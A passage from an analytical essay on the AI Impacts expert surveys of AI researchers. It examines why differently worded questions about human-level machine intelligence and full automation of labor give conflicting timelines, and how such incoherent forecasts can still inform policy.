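If everybody made up an answer, the made-up answers would have to differ by 30 points between the questions. If only half of the people did, their made-up answers would have to differ by at least 60 points. If people ignored the question when making up their answers, the answers would not differ at all.

So the respondents would have to be making up their numbers from the question, which is quite plausible. Someone with no view about automation has little to go on except the wording and whatever examples she has just read, and a FAOL respondent has just read about surgeons. If this reading is right, we should expect wording to have a large effect, which is hard to explain on most of the other readings. We should also expect a smaller gap between HLMI and FAOL among people who had already thought about the subject.

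AI Impacts asked about prior thinking and has released the anonymised answers, so someone could check. In the survey, 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about timing. If that share was the same for both questions, about 130 of them answered on HLMI and 59 on FAOL. The standard error of the difference would be at most 8 points, small enough to detect a 30-point gap.

### Knowledge without a ready number

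An answer that someone forms only when asked can still be well founded. Few people already have an estimate of the number of dentists in their town, but many could work one out in a minute and get within a factor of two.

The statistician Robert Winkler made this point about probabilities in *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967). He used several methods to ask people for their probability distributions over the same quantities, and the methods often gave different distributions. He concluded that a person has no built-in distribution for a statistician to collect. She has knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, and the questioning helps her express it that way.

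Winkler's view fits the survey rather well. A researcher may never have drawn a curve for HLMI, but she knows how quickly her area has moved and which problems no one has solved. On this view, the two framings are two methods of building a curve from that knowledge, so it isn't surprising that they produce different curves. This implies that she had no precise credence before she answered, but her answer may still be informative, since it draws on what she knows about machine learning.

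One result in the survey suggests that some information did go into the answers. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own areas had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them. If someone has worked for eight years and thinks her area has covered a third of the distance, the rest will take another 16 years at the same pace. The median projection calculated this way in 2023 was 19 years. Asking directly gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

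The agreement between 19 and 24 gives some support to the HLMI answers, because respondents reached the two numbers by different routes. But the support is weaker than it looks. The projection covers a single area, which should reach human level before machines can do everything. It also ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% reported faster progress in the first. And a generally optimistic researcher would be optimistic about both the pace so far and the date.

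### Answers that express something else

The best evidence that people express feelings through factual answers comes from research on party politics. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy had done under a particular president, and offered a random subset small payments for correct answers. The payments shrank the gap between the parties considerably, and it shrank further when respondents were also paid something for admitting that they didn't know. Apparently, some partisans had been expressing support for their party, and some had been hiding that they didn't know the answer.

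A researcher's timeline could work in the same way. Someone who says that HLMI is a century off may be distancing herself from colleagues she considers overexcited, and someone who says ten years may be showing that she takes AI seriously. The respondent in the worked example then has nothing to reconcile, because pride in machine learning doesn't entail indifference to people's jobs, and the entailment between HLMI and FAOL doesn't constrain how she feels about them.

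Random assignment limits this explanation, like the others, because it requires the words "machine intelligence" and "labor" to have brought out different feelings in similar groups of people. That could happen. Full automation of labor includes the work of managers, politicians and AI researchers, and respondents who dislike that prospect may give a later date. Nobody has tested whether they do.

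Paying for accuracy would be the natural test, but no one can pay for a correct HLMI date until HLMI arrives. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers have found that it works about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that once somebody has published a median, forecasters can earn money by repeating it. Four waves of ESPAI have been published, so a researcher paid this way would have an incentive to repeat AI Impacts' last result.

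### Sceptics about extinction answers

Much of the scepticism about AI researchers' numbers concerns a different part of the survey, their estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

The strongest psychological claim comes from violet hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argues that most machine-learning researchers have no mental state that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent well. In violet hour's account, many of them distrust abstract arguments that lack direct empirical support, so they don't consider catastrophe as an outcome, but they will still give a number if asked for one in a survey. The comment offers no data, and its explanation fits timelines less well, because researchers who discount abstract arguments about catastrophe still see direct evidence about what machines can do, and many of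 them produce it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with justification more than psychology. They say a probability can be defended by past cases of the same kind, by a trusted model of how the event comes about, or by the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record. The first two are available for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Neither is available for extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining judgements "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a version of the expressive claim, that a high probability of doom has become a way to signal identity and commitment in the AI safety community.

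They argue that a good forecasting record can't justify trusting these numbers. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly overstates some tiny risks. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

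This argument doesn't carry over to timelines. The disputed probabilities for HLMI and FAOL are mostly between 10% and 90%, where a forecaster who is off by 30 percentage points will score visibly worse after a few dozen questions. The survey also covers nearer milestones whose dates will pass within a few years. The lack of past cases does carry over, since no one has seen machines become able to do every job. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using extinction probabilities in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic activity.

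The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he didn't think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He also objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that HLMI would be built. His doubt about respondents' care applies to the timing questions too, because the whole survey takes about 15 minutes.

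O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject the "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" of ESPAI. They quote its extinction question and think such questions hide both uncertainty and diversity among researchers. Their own survey of 4,260 researchers asked what one thing worried people most about AI, and 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction, since a person can give a disaster a 5% chance and worry more about something more likely. They object to surveys' choice of questions, and their result doesn't show that respondents lack beliefs about dates.

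The extinction answers show the same kind of conflict as the timing answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the median answer in 2023 was 5% when the question asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, but 10% when it asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, which is a narrower event. He adds that almost nobody answers 7%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The averages also conflict, at 14–16% for the broader event and 19% for the narrower one.

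In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that worried people did not inflate the survey's result. She looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. That answers the charge of bias. But if people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, 5% may simply be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

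Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Her case for collecting them is that every AI policy already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

### Sceptics about the dates

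Fewer critics discuss the timing answers. A former AI Impacts employee sees the framing gap as a sign that researchers don't answer from a self-consistent model of the future. This claim is more modest than the one about extinction, because people can know a lot without having a consistent model.

Mowshowitz thinks researchers were probably thinking far more clearly about HLMI, so he takes 2047 as mostly what they believe and calls 2116 "not meaningful" except for comparison with other answers to the same wording. His stated reason is that 2047 seems to him within the reasonable range. That is a weak test of whether an answer reports a belief, since people sincerely believe many unreasonable things, and an analyst who keeps only the answers near his own forecast will learn little from a survey. A commenter on his post discarded both dates, suggesting that inconsistent answers reflect emotional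 affiliation with a camp in the AI debate.

Better grounds for treating HLMI and FAOL differently would come from how the answers behave over time.

### Whether the answers respond to anything

The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2060 in the 2022 wave. This stability alone isn't evidence that respondents hold real opinions, because if they all picked at random from the same set of dates, the average of several hundred answers would also be about the same each time.

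But the survey asks for the number of years from now, or for the chance within a number of years, so people drawing answers at random from the same distribution in 2022 would have repeated the 2016 waiting time of 45 years, which would have moved the date to 2067. The actual waiting time in 2022 was about 37 years. The average respondent behaved roughly as if she had a calendar date in mind and had noticed that it was six years closer. For FAOL, however, the waiting time grew from 120 years to 142 over the same period.

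The HLMI forecast then dropped to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing, and chance poorly explains the shift in either HLMI (p = 0.0001) or FAOL (p = 0.0052). If people had made up their answers without regard to the world, those answers would not have shifted together like this.

Most of the difference between the 13-year move in the HLMI date and the 48-year move in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 comes from the flatter FAOL curve. At the 2023 slopes, 13 years on the HLMI curve corresponds to about 26 points of probability, and 48 years on the FAOL curve to about 24. These figures are rough, but the two groups seem to have changed their minds by similar amounts. The change between 2016 and 2022 is stranger, because the FAOL date moved 28 years later, or about 14 points, while the HLMI date did not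 change. The small size of the early waves may explain part of this. In a group of 100 people, chance alone can shift the average by 5 points, which is ten years for FAOL.

So something changed the answers between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. It could have been evidence, since ChatGPT came out and systems did things in public that many researchers hadn't expected so soon. It could also have been mood, since every respondent lived through those advances while AI filled the news, prominent people signed open letters about its dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation.

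A general swing towards awe or alarm should also have raised the answers about extinction, but AI Impacts reports the same median for those answers in 2023 as in 2016. This is only weak evidence against the mood explanation, because a median that sits on a round number is slow to move, and people can become excited about the pace of AI without feeling any differently about where it leads.

A change in mood should also move every milestone in the same direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both and later for 11, but chance may explain the split. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years across tasks. If every forecast had really moved one year earlier and chance had scattered the results by two years, about ten would have appeared to move later. We would need the sampling error for each task to tell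 whether researchers distinguished between them.

By the fourth wave, in December 2024, the HLMI date had moved another five years earlier, although a burst of excitement after ChatGPT might have faded by then. We would expect this shift if respondents were following the technology, but also if their excitement had lasted, and we can't tell which from the survey.

### The gap by region of study

In 2023, respondents who studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 and 2022 this group also expected it significantly sooner than respondents from North American universities did. This difference is a useful test because it appears among people who answered the same question.

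AI Impacts found that the respondents from Asian universities, who gave early dates, also had higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. This counts against reading early dates as expressions of optimism about AI, since optimists should have been cheerful about its consequences too. Respondents might still be expressing something more neutral, such as a sense that AI is powerful, which could lead them to give both early dates and high probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

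O'Donovan's team found a similar mixture when they asked whether artificial general intelligence, which they left undefined, is inevitable. 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which suggests that beliefs about the arrival of AI go together with enthusiasm for it. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Unlike simple enthusiasm, a belief that very capable machines are coming could produce both attitudes, because it gives a person reasons for hope and for fear.

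The gap by region also counts against the answers being random, unless people educated in some places tend to write larger numbers whatever the question. Comparing the two framings can test this. With fixed probabilities, smaller numbers mean fewer years and so an earlier date, but with fixed years they mean lower percentages and so a later date. A habit of writing small numbers would therefore make a group's forecasts earlier in one framing and later in the other, while a real difference in expectations would shift both in the same direction. The released data should show which explanation is right.

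Even if the gap reflects real beliefs, at least one group's average must be far off, and perhaps both are. The groups differ by 11 years, almost as much as answers shifted between 2022 and 2023. Yet the respondents publish at the same venues and can read the same results, and where someone took her first degree has no obvious bearing on when machines will outperform people.

### Incoherent and uninformative are different faults

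The conflict between the answers doesn't by itself show that we can't learn anything from them, though critics sometimes infer this and may be right. Coherence concerns only how a person's answers relate to one another. Answers are informative about a set of events if someone who knows the answers can predict the events better than someone who doesn't, which depends on how the answers relate to the world.

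Suppose two forecasters each answer two questions about each of 100 occupations. The first is whether machines will be able to do every task in the occupation within ten years, and the second is whether they will be able to do the occupation itself by then. As with HLMI and FAOL, assume that a yes to the first entails a yes to the second. Ten years later, the correct answer to both questions turns out to be yes for 50 occupations and no for the other 50.

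| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupation, where both turn out "yes" | 50% and 50% | 90% and 70% |
| Tasks and occupation, where both turn out "no" | 50% and 50% | 40% and 20% |
| Coherent | Yes | No |
| Sure loss to a bookmaker per occupation | None | 20 cents |
| Average squared error per occupation | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The first forecaster is coherent, since her answers fit a probability function that treats each occupation as a separate toss of a fair coin. She is also well calibrated, because half of the things she calls 50% likely happen. But she gives the same answer for everything, so nobody can use her answers to tell one occupation from another.

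The second forecaster makes the same mistake as the respondent in the worked example, but 100 times. She always gives the occupation 20 points less than its tasks, so a bookmaker who knows nothing about AI could win $20 from her over the whole list. Yet anyone who looks at her answers can identify exactly which 50 occupations machines will be able to do.

De Finetti's accuracy result still applies to her. If she replaced both numbers in each pair with their midpoint (80% or 30%), she would be more accurate in every case, and her average error would fall from 0.15 to 0.13. That gain is small compared with her existing lead of 0.35 over the coherent forecaster.

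The first forecaster is plausible too. A respondent who doesn't know what to say about HLMI might type 50 into all three boxes of the fixed-years question. Her answers would be coherent, because a cumulative probability can stay flat. AI Impacts deleted 196 people's falling probabilities, and the rule it used would keep her in the sample. The same rule would remove someone who typed 40, 30 and 80, even though the 80 might reflect years of thought about the subject.

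The two faults may still tend to occur together, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people related questions whose answers had to fit together. When they adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent and gave more weight to the people who had been more coherent to begin with, the combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple average. A person's incoherence is therefore a reason to trust her somewhat less, depending on how incoherent she is. To apply this to HLMI and FAOL, someone would first have to ask the same people both questions.

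Informativeness is harder to check than coherence. If the respondent in the worked example accepts the entailment assumption, her two answers are enough to show that she is incoherent. Checking whether she resembles the second forecaster would require her answers about many events whose outcomes are known. Her answers of 50% and 20% for 2047 can't provide that evidence before 2047, and even then they would cover only two questions.

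## Which uses of the answers survive incoherence

Someone who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain 31% violates the axioms of probability, as does the respondent in the worked example, who gives 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. But the rain probabilities add up to only one point too many, and the forecast is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. How a policy analyst can use the respondent's answers depends on how incoherent they are and what the analyst needs them for.

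### How incoherent the answers are

Around 2000, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed measuring a person's incoherence by the size of the Dutch book it allows. The loss in dollars is useless as a measure, because a bookmaker can double it by doubling the tickets. They therefore divide it by the size of the bets:

degree of incoherence = largest guaranteed loss / size of the bets.

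"Size" can be defined in several ways. If it means the total face value of the tickets, the respondent's sure loss of 30 cents on two $1 tickets gives 0.30 / 2 = 0.15. Other mixtures of tickets give a smaller figure. If the bookmaker sells her HLMI tickets with a face value of *a* dollars and buys FAOL tickets with a face value of *b* dollars, where *a* + *b* = 1, her sure loss is the smaller of 0.8*b* − 0.5*a* and 0.5*a* − 0.2*b*, which is largest when *a* = *b*.

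Other definitions of size, applied to the same two tickets, give other values:

| Size of the bets | Amount | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of all the tickets | $2.00 | 0.15 |
| Largest single ticket | $1.00 | 0.30 |
| Most she could lose on each bet, added up | $1.30 | 0.23 |
| Most the bookmaker could lose on each bet, added up | $0.70 | 0.43 |

So a score of 0.15 can't be interpreted without knowing its normalisation. The choice of normalisation can also change who counts as more incoherent. A colleague might make the same kind of mistake, but of only 10 points, on each of ten unrelated pairs of milestones. Normalised by total face value, the respondent is worse, at 0.15 against 0.05, because spreading the bets over ten pairs doesn't raise the colleague's rate of loss. Normalised by the largest single ticket, the colleague is worse, at 1.00 against 0.30, because the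 bookmaker can bet with $1 tickets on every pair and add up the winnings.

The philosopher Julia Staffel prefers the second kind of measure because it counts everything wrong with a person's credences, not only the worst part. The two measures also correspond to two ways of measuring the change needed to make the answers coherent. The respondent has to move at least one answer by 15 points or more, and the two answers by at least 30 points in total.

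In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) and in joint work with Glauber De Bona, Staffel argues that people who can't be perfectly coherent still have reason to become more coherent, because the benefits of coherence come in degrees. Suppose the respondent moves both answers a third of the way to 35%, so that they become 45% and 25%. A bookmaker can still guarantee that she loses money, but the guaranteed loss falls from 30 cents to 20. Her squared error also falls whatever happens, from 0.89 to 0.865 if both milestones arrive, from 0.29 to 0.265 if neither does, and from 0.89 to 0.765 if only FAOL does.

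Becoming more coherent can make her less accurate, depending on which way she moves. If she lowers HLMI to 40% and leaves FAOL at 20%, the book again shrinks to 20 cents, but her error rises from 0.89 to 1.00 if both milestones arrive.

The measure also describes the survey's conflict better than the dates do. When Adamczewski reran AI Impacts' original method on the 2023 data, the average answer for FAOL reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, six years before the published date. The average for HLMI reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The two curves are therefore about 30 points apart in both 2047 and 2110. Anyone who adopts both curves as her own has a degree of incoherence of about 0.15, by face value, in each year.

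### Conclusions that hold under every repair

In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. If HLMI will arrive, then either HLMI will arrive or the moon is made of cheese. If HLMI also won't arrive, the moon must be made of cheese. Similarly, if we take the respondent's answers as premises, together with the entailment assumption they imply that 0.2 is at least 0.5, and from that we can derive any probability for anything.

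When a friend gives an inconsistent account of an accident, we instead ask what would be true on any sensible way of sorting it out. In 1970, the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor turned this into a rule for inconsistent premises: accept only what follows from every largest consistent selection of them. The respondent's case has three premises: 50% for HLMI, 20% for FAOL, and the entailment. Any two of them are consistent. If we drop her FAOL answer, FAOL must be at least 50% likely. If we drop her HLMI answer or the entailment, FAOL stays at 20%. So FAOL by 2047 is at least 20% likely on every selection.

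Incoherent probabilities can be repaired by compromise as well as by deletion, so the test for them is slightly different. A conclusion survives if it holds under every coherent repair that the evidence allows. If all we know is that her considered opinion lies somewhere between her two answers, the possible repairs are the pairs that keep both numbers between 20% and 50%, with FAOL at least as high as HLMI. The conclusion that FAOL is at least 20% likely survives, but the conclusion that HLMI is more likely than FAOL fails under every one of these repairs, even though her two answers together seem to imply it.

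Suppose a government is considering a retraining scheme that will save $10 billion if FAOL arrives by 2047 and nothing otherwise. If the scheme costs $1 billion, it is worth adopting when the probability of FAOL by 2047 is above 10%. Both of the respondent's answers, 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, are above that, and the expected net gains are $4 billion and $1 billion. If the scheme costs $3 billion, the probability must be above 30%. The scheme then has an expected net gain of $2 billion at 50% and an expected net loss of $1 billion at 20%, so the decision depends on which answer the government uses. Averaging the answers doesn't settle the matter, because the least-squares repair gives 35%, which is above the threshold, while the repair that gives more weight to her FAOL answer gives 26%, which is below it.

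What she should do about each scheme depends on what her answers are:

| Reading of her answers | Scheme that needs 10% | Scheme that needs 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reports | Adopt | Adopt at 35%, reject at 26%; depends on which answer is noisier |
| Points within an imprecise credence | Adopt, since her whole range is above 10% | No verdict, since her range includes 30% |
| Rankings | No verdict, unless she also ranks FAOL against a known 10% chance | No verdict, unless she also ranks FAOL against a known 30% chance |
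| Expressions of attitude | No verdict | No verdict |
| No evidence | No verdict | No verdict |
| Fragmentation | Adopt, whether she is thinking of tasks or occupations | Adopt when thinking of tasks, reject when thinking of occupations |

The cheap scheme fails on some versions of the noisy-report reading. In the model that Costello and Watts tested on weather judgements, someone who misreads 15% of her memories will report 20% on average for an event she really thinks 7% likely. The scheme fails if the respondent arrived at her FAOL answer this way and her HLMI answer is the one to discard. So the test always depends on a prior judgement about which repairs are allowed, and that judgement needs a defence.

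We can also calculate how much resolving the conflict is worth. Suppose the respondent would settle on either 50% or 20% after more thought, and considers these equally likely. For the expensive scheme, acting now on 35% has an expected gain of $0.5 billion. If she thinks first, she will adopt the scheme at 50%, for a gain of $2 billion, and reject it at 20%, so the average gain is $1 billion. Resolving the conflict is therefore worth up to $0.5 billion. For the cheap scheme it is worth nothing, because she would adopt that scheme either way.

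### One year for the headline

The survey's results usually reach the public as a single year. Adamczewski checked 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the preprint of the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but some press coverage has the same emphasis. VentureBeat's headline reported a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks within 20 years, and FAOL appeared only in the body of the article.

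Citing HLMI alone assumes that the HLMI answers match researchers' credences and that the FAOL answers don't. This choice has some support, since more people answered the HLMI question and the HLMI date has moved less between waves. But neither fact shows that the words "every task" don't distort people's answers, and a distortion that was the same in every wave would leave the date just as steady. Citing HLMI alone also doesn't give a single year, because the two framings produce different HLMI dates. In Adamczewski's table of the raw 2023 answers, the median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043, while the median respondent who gave probabilities didn't reach 50% until the 40-year horizon, in 2063.

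AI Impacts weights the two framings equally, which treats them as two noisy measurements of one opinion, with errors of about the same size in opposite directions. The published 2047 is ten years too early if the respondents who gave probabilities were right, and seven years too late if those who gave years were right. AI Impacts doesn't combine the HLMI and FAOL answers this way, and it kept them separate again in the fourth wave. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey team thinks differences in definitions and in how the questions are posed may contribute to the gap.

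Adamczewski thinks that keeping the HLMI and FAOL answers apart is a mistake. He regards them as answers to two framings of the same question, which should in principle agree. He also argues that only one number will be remembered, so publishing two lets readers pick whichever suits them. He instead fits each person's answers with a flexible curve that passes exactly through all three points. He then resamples the FAOL answers until they count as much as the HLMI answers, pools everything, and takes the median probability for each year. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts announced the work in a blog post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, as an improvement on its earlier analysis.

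The pooled forecast also assumes that answers about tasks and occupations are noisy reports of one opinion. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree, which is close to Winkler's view that questioning creates an opinion that wasn't there before. He replies that a useful result requires pooling, and that anyone who objects should also stop pooling the two framings. The first point shows only that a pooled number is convenient. The second is a fair challenge to AI Impacts' practice, though one could answer that the two framings certainly concern the same event, whereas tasks and occupations may not.

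For 2073, the average HLMI respondent gives a probability well above 50% and the average FAOL respondent gives one well below it. The pooled date falls between the two groups, so it depends heavily on how much weight each group gets. Without the resampling, HLMI respondents would outnumber FAOL respondents by more than two to one, and the date would presumably be earlier. Pooling by median rather than mean also matters, and Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is better. His pooled median for 2048 is 20%, while the plain average of the two published curves is about 35%. The government could therefore reject the $3 billion scheme under one defensible way of pooling the same answers and adopt it under another.

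Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to a single year. He suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Giving two dates is better than giving one because it shows how uncertain the forecast is. But each half of that summary conflicts with the answers to one of the question wordings. The average HLMI answer gives about an even chance by 2048, which is too high to call unlikely. The average FAOL answer is still below 50% in 2103, and on the original method it doesn't reach 80% until 2843, though that date probably reflects the curve-fitting more than anyone's opinion.

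Another response to the gap is to deny that the answers conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's 2026 review, leads with 2047, mentions the 69-year gap, and treats FAOL as partly a matter of deployment, contrary to the survey's instructions. On that account, researchers reported compatible opinions about two different events. The review's methods chapter also describes HLMI as carrying out most human professions as well as a typical human would. That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Under it, HLMI would not entail FAOL, but AI Impacts' respondents were given a different definition.

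RAND recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around, so its advice doesn't depend on this mistake. A planner can prepare both for full automation in the 2040s and for none until the next century without relying on either date being right.

In the 2023 survey, none of the published averages gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at everything before 2040, under any wording or framing. It is therefore wrong to cite the survey as showing that researchers generally expected this by the early 2030s.

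### Probabilities for a calculation

Someone who needs a probability for a cost-benefit calculation can get quite different results from the two questions. With $10 billion at stake, the HLMI average for 2047 justifies spending up to $5 billion, and the FAOL average up to about $2 billion. These limits have the same order of magnitude, but any more precise figure depends on which wording the analyst trusts. The difference can change some decisions and not others, so the practical step is to run the calculation with both probabilities and see whether the decision changes.

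Claims of "at least a 10% chance" by some year survive incoherence better because they need only a lower bound. On the 2023 averages, "at least 10% by 2027" holds only under the HLMI wording, while "at least 10% by 2037" holds under both wordings.

The claim is a little weaker if we separate the framings. In Adamczewski's tables, respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL averaged 6% for 10 years ahead and 12% for 20 years, and a straight line between the two puts 10% at about 2040. FAOL respondents who gave years tended to expect it earlier. So "at least 10% by 2043" holds for the average answer under both wordings and both framings, and it is strong enough for the government's cheap scheme.

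The typical respondent gave FAOL less than a 10% chance by 2043. The median answer for 20 years ahead was 2%, and the median reached 10% only at 50 years. Among FAOL respondents who gave years, the median for a 10% chance was 40 years. The average probability is higher because a minority gave large probabilities, so it doesn't describe what most researchers think.

For the scheme, though, the average is probably the right figure. Suppose the analyst doesn't know which respondents are better informed and treats each as equally likely to have the right probability. If one in five gives FAOL 60% and the others give it 1%, her own probability should be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 13%, though the median is 1%. This calculation assumes that the high answers are credences. If they come from people who misread the question, as some of those who gave falling probabilities apparently did, the average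 is too high and the median may be better.

### The trend between waves

If each wording adds the same bias b to people's real credence π in every wave, then the answers to that wording in two successive waves are π₁ + b and π₂ + b, and the change between them is π₂ − π₁. A trend can therefore be informative even when neither wording is accurate, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows whether someone is losing weight.

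The dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again by the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 shift is visible even across framings, because the later of the two 2023 estimates for HLMI, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. A reader who thinks AI Impacts should have used only the fixed-years framing still has to accept that the expected date for HLMI moved earlier.

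The change is less uniform over the whole period from 2016 to 2023. The FAOL date moved later between 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues found that the 10% date for FAOL was later in 2023 than in 2016, although the 50% date was earlier. RAND's review calls the direction of change robust across definitions, based on the step from 2022 to 2023. That is right for that step, but since 2016 researchers' timelines have been getting shorter only for HLMI.

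The size of the change doesn't survive incoherence either. Portfolio reports that the horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. For FAOL it shrank from 120 years to 74. The HLMI horizon fell more as a proportion (60%, against a little under 40% for FAOL), but the FAOL horizon fell more in years (46, against 27 for HLMI). A fixed bias in probability cancels out when probabilities are compared, but not when dates are compared, because the FAOL curve is so much flatter. Analysts measuring the trend should compare the probabilities for a fixed calendar year.

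All this assumes that the bias is fixed, but it may have changed. After ChatGPT, "every task" might bring to mind the things a chatbot does well, which would move the HLMI dates earlier without any change in what people believe about surgeons and electricians. The FAOL respondents, who had just estimated dates for four occupations, would be less affected, and their dates moved earlier too. The agreement between the two wordings since 2022 is therefore better evidence of a real change than either trend alone, though it doesn't rule out a general change of mood.

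### Disagreement among researchers

Most of the evidence that respondents disagree survives the conflict, as long as the analyst compares people who answered the same question in the same form. In 2023, among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% gave 4% or less and 15% gave 75% or more. Wording cannot explain that spread, because they all read the same question.

Random error could explain some of the spread in answers. The weather experiment suggested errors with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If everyone held the same opinion and their reports varied by that much, the middle 70% of answers would cover about 29 points, but they actually cover 71. Arbitrary picks from imprecise credences could produce a range that wide only if nearly everyone's credence stretched from almost zero to three-quarters, and in that case the researchers would hardly have opinions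 to disagree about.

For FAOL, however, Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, so an average of 45% for either year would match almost nobody's answer. A planner would learn more from knowing that one camp considers full automation this century nearly certain and another considers it nearly impossible. She can then ask about each camp's reasons.

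Pooling HLMI and FAOL answers makes disagreement look larger than it is. In Adamczewski's merged results, the middle half of respondents give probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. Part of that range arises because two groups read different questions, and they might have agreed if they had read the same one. The separate ranges for each wording are therefore better for judging how far researchers differ. The pooled range shows how widely answers vary across both respondents and wordings.

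The researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much" and 46% said "a moderate amount". Some of the 44% may be right, since people near the middle of a wide range don't differ much from a typical colleague. But the answers are spread so widely that far more than a tenth of respondents must be a long way from the middle.
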